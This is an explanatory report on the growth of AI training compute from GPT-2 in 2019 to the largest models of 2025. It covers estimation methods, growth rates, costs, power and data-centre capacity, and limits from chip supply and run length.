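# Growth in AI training compute from 2019 to 2025 and its effect on coding, science and mathematics

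## What training compute is and why its growth since 2019 matters

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. It excludes the experiments that precede the final training run and the computation the model performs once people start using it. The largest models of 2025 used roughly 100,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, a language model that the American company OpenAI announced in 2019. Over the same years, language models went from writing passages that made sense about half the time to fixing bugs in real software, answering graduate-level science questions and solving competition mathematics problems. Many researchers credit the extra compute with most of that improvement, and forecasters extend the trend to predict what AI will do for science.

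### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About four tokens make three English words, according to *Scaling up* (2025), an overview from the statistics website Our World in Data.

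In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and shifts each parameter very slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process repeats across the whole body of text. GPT-2's training text was 40 gigabytes from about 8 million web pages. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, describes collecting these pages by following links that users of the discussion site Reddit had posted and other users had voted up.

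Learning to predict the next word can teach a model more than style, because ordinary text contains many small demonstrations of other tasks. For example, a news story may quote a politician in French and then give the English translation, which a model that has learned some French will predict better. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn many tasks this way, without anyone labelling the examples.

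All later training is called post-training. Developers may fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether an answer matches the known one or a program passes its tests. Reinforcement learning is the main technique used to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

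Reasoning models have also made inference compute important. This is the computation a trained model uses when it answers, and a reasoning model that writes pages of working uses far more of it than GPT-2 did. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time somebody asks a question. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. A comparison of training compute in 2019 and 2025 therefore misses part of what changed.

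### FLOP, orders of magnitude and logarithmic charts

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Every parameter adds a few operations for every token, so doubling either the number of parameters or the amount of text roughly doubles the compute needed. According to Our World in Data, one high-end graphics card running at full capacity for a year would complete about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The most compute-intensive model in its data at the start of 2025 had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take that card about 45,000 years.

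Growth this large is easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Growth of 100,000-fold is five orders of magnitude. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard kept by the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models (here, the five largest) at a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Six years at that rate come to about 16,000-fold, well short of 100,000-fold. Much of the gap depends on where the count begins. A count that starts from GPT-2 includes the jump to GPT-3, which OpenAI described a year later in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) and which had about a hundred times the parameters and a hundred times the data.

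Charts of compute almost always use a logarithmic axis, on which each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Growth at a constant rate then appears as a straight line. On an ordinary axis, a 100,000-fold rise would look nearly flat for most of its length and climb steeply at the end. The drawback of a logarithmic axis is that large differences look small, and a factor of two is barely visible.

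Charts that plot test scores against compute are easy to misread because usually only the compute axis is logarithmic. A straight line then means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor, such as ten, so the same line can be described as steady progress or as steeply diminishing returns. Radford and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they compared four versions of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

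### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark often used in this field. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would reach about 90%. Readers need such reference points to interpret a score, because 30% is barely better than guessing on MMLU but might be impressive on a test with open answers.

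A model's score also depends on the scoring rule. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) presents APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems collected from coding websites. APPS runs each program that a model writes against a series of test cases. The score can be the average share of test cases passed or the share of problems on which the program passes every one. GPT-2 scored 8% on the first measure and 0.7% on the second. Even under the stricter rule, a wrong program can pass if a problem has few tests. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand 12 problems that another model had apparently solved and that had only two test cases each, and found that 8 of the solutions were wrong.

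Training text can also contain the test questions. OpenAI tried to remove them from GPT-3's data, but a bug left some in, and by then retraining would have cost too much. When the developers rescored the model using only questions they had not found in the training data, most results changed little.

A benchmark is saturated when the top models all score so high that it no longer separates them. Models passed the human score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, about a year after its release. Researchers replaced it with the harder SuperGLUE in 2019, and about a year later models had essentially matched people on that as well. Hardly any single test can track progress over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, because GPT-2 would have scored zero or at chance on a test hard enough for a 2025 model. Epoch AI therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many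 benchmarks into a single scale.

### What GPT-2 could and could not do

GPT-2 impressed people in 2019 mainly with its writing. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), reported that it produced reasonable passages about half the time on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It could do poorly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. It set records on seven of eight tests of text prediction without training on the tests' data, but Radford and colleagues judged it "still far from use-able" for practical tasks.

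GPT-2 had little factual knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual queries, it got 4.1% right, while systems that could look things up got 30 to 50%. Radford tried 100 of the questions himself and got 14 right. Among the answers to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability, it correctly named Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species* and mitosis as the process that divides a nucleus into two identical ones. Others were wrong, such as parthenogenesis as the way green algae reproduce and Montana as the state on Montana's western border. On MMLU, after fine-tuning on other question sets, it scored 32.4% overall and 30.2% in science, technology and mathematics, the latter five points above guessing.

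GPT-2 was worse at arithmetic. By some accounts that Our World in Data cites, it could not reliably count to ten. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-2 solved only 6.9% of problems in MATH, a set of 12,500 from school competitions, even after additional training on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who did not like mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

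GPT-2 had seen almost no code, so the APPS researchers trained it further on 30 gigabytes of Python programs before testing it. It then fully solved 0.68% of the problems. It solved 1.3% of the introductory ones, which a programmer with a year or two of experience should manage, and none at competition level. One correct solution counted the even numbers contained in a string of digits by trying every possibility in turn, while a failed one looked like competent combinatorics but passed no tests. Both the code and the mathematics scores overstate what the 2019 model could do as released, because they include training that OpenAI never gave it.

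In late 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they answer most questions on exams that specialists designed to be too hard for them. They have also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

### The claim under examination

OpenAI expected some of this, hypothesizing in its GPT-2 announcement that performance would rise with more compute and data. A month later, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the idea its best-known form. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

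Sutton's evidence was that methods relying on computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Chess researchers had tried to build an understanding of the game into their programs, but in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that encoded knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed features. Sutton argues that building in knowledge helps at first but later gets in the way, which is a bitter lesson for the researchers who built it in.

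Sutton's historical argument is persuasive, though all his cases are ones where computation won. His claim is about which kind of method wins, and he did not estimate how much ability a given increase in compute would produce. The falling price of computation, which he gave as the reason, explains only part of the later growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimated that training costs grew 3.5-fold a year, so developers achieved most of the increase by spending more.

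The more specific modern claim is that training compute grew about 100,000-fold and that capability increased as a result. Supporting it requires separate evidence that compute grew by that much, that capability increased, and that the growth in compute caused the increase.

Training compute grew from 2019 to 2025. This claim rests on counts of the computation used, or on careful estimates where developers keep their figures private, and its truth does not depend on what the models can do.

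Measuring the growth in compute can't establish that it caused the gains, because data and methods changed over the same years. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing models that differ in size and little else. On MMLU, versions of GPT-3 with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. But UnifiedQA, which has 11 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on other question sets, scored 48.9%. On APPS and MATH, the largest GPT-3 scored below GPT-2, because the researchers had given GPT-2 special training and had shown GPT-3 only a few worked examples.

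Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated the trend in MATH scores with model size and found that a score of 40% would take about 10^35 parameters. That number was impractical, so they concluded that the field would need new algorithms. By 2025, as Bengio and colleagues record, systems from Google and OpenAI were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. These systems used new methods and had far fewer than 10^35 parameters. In 2021, letting a model write out its steps before answering had lowered its score on MATH, but the same practice later became the chief strength of reasoning models.

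Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that this does not count against compute, because the most important innovations are ways of using more compute, and reinforcement learning for reasoning worked only once models had grown large enough. This may well be right, but it makes the claim hard to refute, since the success of any method that uses more compute is then credited to compute.

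The size of pretraining runs is a poor explanation for the recent speed-up in AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, roughly when developers introduced reasoning models and began using more reinforcement learning. Yet the growth of pretraining runs paused around that time. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

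**The growth will keep producing gains that matter to science.** The evidence for this claim is extrapolated from existing data. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025, and it extends benchmark trends to match. This method doesn't work for tasks on which models still score at chance, because there is no trend to extend. Epoch AI gave proving a substantive new theorem without human help as an example of a task on which scaling had so far brought little improvement, but models were doing it little more than a year later.

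Higher scores also have to lead to finished research, and in some fields other steps, such as clinical trials, determine how long that takes. According to Epoch AI, any drug that completes clinical trials and wins approval by 2030 was already in development in 2025.

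## How training compute is estimated and how fast it grew

Developers rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, so most figures are estimates by outsiders. The usual source is Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database of more than 3,000 models. Some of its figures are accurate to within a factor of three, while others could be off by a factor of thirty, depending mainly on how much the developer disclosed.

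### Counting the operations

The more reliable method is to count the arithmetic that training requires. During training, a model processes each token in two passes. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes one multiplication (the incoming signal times the strength of the connection) and one addition (of the result to a running total) for each parameter. It therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token.

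The backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters, and it costs twice as much. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why. For each layer, the training algorithm has to calculate how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed, and also how it would change if the layer's input changed. It needs the second result in order to repeat the procedure on the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which makes 4 FLOP per parameter. The adjustment itself adds little, because developers usually make it once for a large batch of tokens. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

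training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model that goes through the same text twice has processed twice as many tokens, so repeated passes count in full.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10^23.

For mixture-of-experts models, the compute estimate counts only the active parameters, which are those used to process a given token. These models divide much of the network into blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for any one token. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute, 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, corresponds to about 36 trillion tokens with 22 billion active parameters. Using all 235 billion would make the estimate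 nearly eleven times too large.

GPT-2's training compute is hard to estimate because the number of training tokens is uncertain. Our World in Data estimates that its training text had 4 billion tokens, and one pass through them would take 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-2 is 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, which would mean about 50 passes. The text may have been closer to 10 billion tokens, since it was 40 gigabytes and a token is roughly four characters. About 20 passes would then be enough. GPT-2's figure, the starting point of the 100,000-fold comparison, is therefore less certain than GPT-3's.

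### Counting the chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. It depends on the number format, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, used in many of the largest runs of 2024 and 2025, has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format, according to the guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026). Real training runs fall well short of the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed a run achieves, and Epoch AI's database documentation, *Estimation*, gives 30 to 50% as typical of large runs.

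GPT-3 was trained on Nvidia's older V100 chips, which peak at 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI cites a reported utilisation of 25%. At that utilisation, each chip would have completed about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP a day, so 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP would take about 117,000 chip-days, such as 10,000 chips running for just under 12 days. This calculation uses the operation-counting estimate, so it only confirms that the estimate is physically plausible. Where Epoch AI had enough information to apply both methods independently to a model, the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7.

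GPT-4's training compute is estimated mainly from the chips used. Leaked data reported by Transformer suggests that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, according to the reference page *Compute FLOPs*. At full speed for 95 days, the cluster would have completed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Utilisation of one third gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate. The result stays between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP if utilisation is 30 to 50% and training lasted 90 to 100 days.

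If the leak is right, the estimate is accurate to within a factor of two. Epoch AI nevertheless uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate, the lowest of its three grades, because the evidence is secondhand. Each grade corresponds to a 90% confidence interval, which extends a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". With a factor of 31, GPT-4 could have used only about twice as much compute as GPT-3, or more than any training run known by the end of 2025. That interval is probably too wide, because the reported chips and dates are consistent with a much narrower range.

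### Inferring compute from test scores

Some developers disclose too little for either method. Epoch AI has sometimes estimated their models' compute from benchmark results instead. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models for which both are known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model in question, and takes the median across benchmarks.

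Epoch AI tested this procedure on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

This kind of overestimate would be expected for a model trained with unusually efficient methods, because it scores well for its compute and so appears to have used more than it did. Epoch AI relied on benchmark scores for two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its estimates for them could be too high for the same reason.

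Estimates of this kind also can't be used as evidence that compute raises scores, because they are calculated on the assumption that it does. Epoch AI advises analysts to exclude them from any study of that relationship.

### Testing the 100,000-fold figure

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the models most often compared with GPT-2. Grok 4 comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-2 | Evidence and uncertainty |
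|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1 | Published size; uncertain number of passes over the text |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 160 | Published size and token count; within a factor of 3 by Epoch AI's rules |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 11,000 | Leaked chip count and duration; nominally within a factor of 31 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 110,000 | Estimated cluster and duration; roughly 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 |
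| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 260,000 | Vague company statements; possibly half as much |

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which at 40% utilisation gives a range of 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's own figure for the model was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a mid-2025 list, where it was based partly on benchmark scores, and rose to about 4 × 10^26 in a later copy of the database on the dashboard *Power & grid demand*. The figure for Grok 3 fell from 4.6 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

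Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew of Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up since. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, that is at most 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so a total of 5 × 10^26 implies 57% utilisation. This is above the typical range, although Google reported almost the same rate for a 2022 model. At 30 to 50% utilisation, Grok 4 would have used 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Even the lowest figure is more than 100,000 times GPT-2's compute.

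The 100,000-fold figure is about right as a comparison between GPT-2 and the largest models of 2025, but it considerably overstates how fast the largest training runs grew. A 100,000-fold increase in six years requires growth of 6.8 times a year. Epoch AI's headline rate for notable models since 2010, 4.4 times a year, produces about a 7,000-fold increase over the same period, and 5 times a year produces about 16,000-fold.

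The discrepancy arises because GPT-2 was not one of the largest training runs of 2019. That October, Google released T5-11B, a language model trained with 17 times as much compute as GPT-2. AlphaStar, a system from Google's sister company DeepMind that played the video game StarCraft II, used 58 times as much as GPT-2. Google had already trained a translation system in 2016 with more than three times GPT-2's compute. The choice of final model also matters, because some of the best models of 2025 were far from the largest. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 1.6 times as much as GPT-4.

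| Starting model (2019) | To Claude 3.7 Sonnet | To GPT-4.5 | To Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 17,000-fold | 110,000-fold | 260,000-fold |
| T5-11B | 1,000-fold | 6,400-fold | 15,000-fold |
| AlphaStar | 300-fold | 1,900-fold | 4,500-fold |

Training compute grew by a factor of 7.0 a year from GPT-2 to Grok 4, compared with 5.4 from T5-11B to Grok 4 and 4.4 from AlphaStar to Grok 4. The last two rates are close to the published trends. The rate from GPT-2 is higher mostly because OpenAI multiplied its training compute by about 160 in the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew another 1,600-fold over more than five years, or a little over 4 times a year.

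### Fitting a growth rate

A growth rate calculated from two models depends heavily on which two are chosen, so Epoch AI fits a trend to many. It plots the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the factor by which compute multiplies each year. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeats the fit on many random resamples of the data.

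Epoch AI applied this method to models released up to May 2024 and estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. The exact figure depended on which models it included. A model counts as "notable" here if it set a record on a recognised benchmark, received more than 1,000 citations, was widely used or was historically important.

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | Uncertainty interval |
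|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6× |
| Ten largest at the time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7× |
| Ten largest at the time of release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9× |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4 to 12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3× |

Epoch AI attributes the unusually high growth rate for language models to their starting small compared with other AI models and growing quickly until they caught up with the largest ones, around the time of GPT-3. After that, they could grow only as fast as the frontier itself. GPT-2 came out before they caught up, so a growth rate measured from GPT-2 combines a one-off jump with the continuing trend. Epoch AI also fitted a line to OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone and got 10.9 times a year, but with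 only five models the interval ran from 4 to 63.

The estimated growth rate depends little on how many models count as the frontier. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the 5 largest models to the 20 largest, and the rate since 2010 stayed between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year. An older definition, which selected models well above the average of their period, would have given 3.7. Individual outliers can have a larger effect. The rate of 4.2 since 2018 excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017 that used most of their compute for simulated games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3 because they raise the starting level. However, Epoch AI's 2025 table lists both at under 10^21 FLOP, less than GPT-2, and at that size they would not be outliers. The newer figures may exclude the simulated games.

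Later estimates are similar. Epoch AI found growth of 4.2 times a year across 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at the time, excluding models fine-tuned from existing ones. A regression on 428 notable models up to 2025 gave 4.7, although the headline above it gives 4.4. Release date accounted for only 60% of the variation in that sample.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the five largest language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year, a figure it last updated on 5 November 2026. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months and has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Epoch AI's summary of its main findings gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year, which would mean growth of between 4,100-fold and 47,000-fold over six years.

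Epoch AI checked its 2024 result by projecting forward from GPT-3. At growth of 4 times a year, the largest model would have used 1 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and at 5 times a year, 3 × 10^25. The estimate for GPT-4 falls between these figures, but the check is not independent because the fitted data included GPT-4. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the ten largest. A 2020 forecast using those rates would have put the largest model in March 2023 between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a ninefold range after less than three years.

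These trends describe the largest models, which are not always the best. Training compute grew much more slowly among the best-performing models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5 times a year would have meant a 56-fold increase over the same period.

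### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI counts only the final run as training compute. It excludes trial runs because it considers the final run the most important for reproducing a result and because developers seldom report the rest. But trial runs are expensive. Epoch AI infers from documents OpenAI showed to investors that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI's ranges for the size, duration and hourly price of the GPT-4.5 run imply that it cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of that budget even at the upper end.

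This omission would not distort the growth rate if experiments and final runs grew at the same rate, but they don't always. OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, yet GPT-5, released that year, probably had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5.

Reinforcement learning adds to training compute and makes the total harder to estimate. The factor of 6 applies only when every token goes through a forward and a backward pass. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates its own attempts, at about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and the developer may discard many of them before the backward pass. This had little effect on estimates until late 2024, because pretraining typically used 100 times as much compute as all later training. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI guessed that reinforcement learning added between 1% and 30%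 to the compute of the underlying model. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on its DeepSeek-V3, used about 18% more compute in total than V3.

Developers can use a large model to write training text, called synthetic data, for a smaller one. The smaller model's compute total then understates the computation behind it, because it omits the larger model's training. Epoch AI has not settled whether to include that training. Including it would count the same computation again for every model that learned from the text.

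Epoch AI counts every FLOP equally, whatever its number format. Training before 2019 mostly used 32-bit numbers, and later runs moved to 16-bit formats, which are less precise but faster. Part of the recorded growth therefore consists of less precise operations. Counting them equally is reasonable for most purposes, since models learn well enough with them.

Finally, some models have no compute estimate, including 26 of the 70 notable models newly trained in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Benchmark scores can't be used to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because the scores also reflect the extra computation these models use when answering. In mid-2025, Epoch AI could say only that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had probably used more than 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 is the largest known training run of 2025, but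 a company that discloses less than xAI may have carried out a larger one.

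## What made larger training runs possible and what could limit them

Developers increased training compute mainly by using more chips, though they also trained for longer and switched to faster chips. The cost of the largest runs rose steeply as a result. Training runs are growing faster than the supply of chips and electricity, so their recent growth can't continue indefinitely.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

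Epoch AI estimated how much each factor contributed for models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at the time.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91× | about 40% |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71× | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48× | about 27% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74 to 4.62× | |

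The factors multiply, so their shares of the growth come from the logarithms of their growth rates. The product of the three rates is 3.6, below the measured 4.17. Many models lack a figure for at least one factor, so each rate describes a slightly different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, which is not significantly different statistically from 4.17. Utilisation may also have added a little, rising by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had an estimate.

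GPT-4 used about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3. If GPT-3 ran on 10,000 chips, GPT-4 used 2.5 times as many, each 2.5 times as fast, and utilisation rose from 25% to about a third. Together, these changes increased compute by a factor of 8. Training for about 95 days instead of 12 added another factor of 8. Longer training mattered much less for GPT-4.5, whose run lasted less than twice as long as GPT-4's. Its H100 chips were about three times as fast as GPT-4's A100s.

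Part of the gain in chip speed came from lower numerical precision. Chips are roughly ten times faster with a specialised 16-bit format than with ordinary 32-bit numbers, according to an estimate on the electronics website ALLPCB. The H100 doubles its speed again with 8-bit numbers. Each reduction in precision gives a one-off gain, and few bits are left to remove.

Other hardware improvements can continue for longer. Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least another 50-fold improvement, enough for about 11 years of improvement at 1.41 times a year. Memory is improving more slowly. According to ALLPCB, computing speed doubles about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and the speed of reading from memory double about every four. Faster chips may therefore spend more of their time waiting for data.

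Data on computer clusters support the breakdown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading clusters doubled every nine months, or grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. This is close to the factor of 2.4 obtained by multiplying the growth in chip numbers by the growth in chip speed.

### The cost of a training run

The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but the chips were still useful after the run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) therefore counted only the value that chips lost during training, plus the electricity. By this measure, GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train. AlphaGo Zero, the most expensive run of 2017, cost $600,000.

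Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. At that rate, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. When they used cloud rental prices instead, costs grew at a similar rate, 2.6-fold a year, but were about twice as high. Estimates for individual models are uncertain by a factor of three or more.

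Epoch AI currently estimates that spending on training runs is growing 3.5-fold a year, about what the growth in compute would imply. Chip performance per dollar has risen by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, so increasing compute fivefold in a year requires about 3.4 times as much money.

The record cost of a single training run has risen more slowly. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg plots Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds roughly a tenfold increase since GPT-4, or about twofold a year. If GPT-4 cost $40 million, the record is around $400 million, whereas growth of 2.4-fold a year would have brought it to about $740 million. Missing estimates for recent models may explain the shortfall.

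### Power and the largest data centres

Electricity made up only 2 to 6% of development costs for the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in most detail, but getting enough of it to one site is harder than paying for it. T5-11B drew about 0.2 megawatts (MW) during training in 2019, according to Epoch AI. GPT-3 drew 4.8 MW, GPT-4 19 MW and Grok 3, in early 2025, 110 MW. Most of the increase came from using more chips, since the power draw of each chip rises by only a few percent a year.

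The power needed for training runs has grown much more slowly than the compute they use. Grok 3 used about 1,100 times as much compute as GPT-3 but drew only 23 times as much power, because its run was longer and its chips did more computation per unit of energy.

The largest known AI data centre in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment draws 1,246 MW and has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. The second largest by computing power is a site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. It has the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100s.

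The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre, could complete about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months if all of it ran at 40% utilisation, nine times the estimate for training Grok 4. If the largest training run had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, by December 2026 it would have needed all of Colossus 2 for about three months, although companies usually divide such sites among many uses.

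Epoch AI expects no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2027 if the trend continued. The only planned sites that would be large enough around that time are one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, due in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion, due in January 2028.

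### How long a run can usefully last

A developer aiming for a particular release date gets more training time by starting early, but can use better chips and methods by waiting. Beyond a certain training length, starting even earlier produces a worse model.

Epoch AI estimated this limit by assuming that better methods make training three times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Waiting a year then makes each day of training about 4.05 times as productive. For a run lasting L years and ending on a fixed date:

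result of the run ∝ L ÷ 4.05^L

The result is greatest when L is 1 ÷ ln(4.05) years, or about 8.6 months. The uncertainty interval is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because estimates of progress in methods vary so much.

The exact length of a run matters little near this optimum. By the same formula, a run of six months or a year achieves 94% of the best result. An 18-month run achieves only 70%, despite using the chips for twice as long as the optimal run.

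Epoch AI found that run length for the five largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

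A post on the forum LessWrong, *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, challenged this model using data on actual runs. One commenter conceded that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still defended a limit of about a year on training runs as long as chips and methods keep improving quickly.

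Developers may stop training well before the limit. In 2025, Epoch AI cited reports that the largest runs had settled at around two months. By the formula above, a two-month run achieves only half the best result, so competition to release models may restrict run length more than progress in chips and methods does.

### Chip supply

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at a constant rate, the total computing power of the world's AI chips will eventually grow at that rate too. The computing power used in training runs has been growing faster, at fivefold a year.

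Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while because each run uses only a small share of it, about 2.5% in 2025 according to Epoch AI. If run length stays constant, the share needed would double every year, reaching 20% after three years, 80% after five, and 100% after about 5.3, around the end of 2030.

In practice the limit would come sooner, because no company has all the chips and each needs some for experiments and serving customers. A company with 20% of the world's chips would have to devote all of them to one run by 2028.

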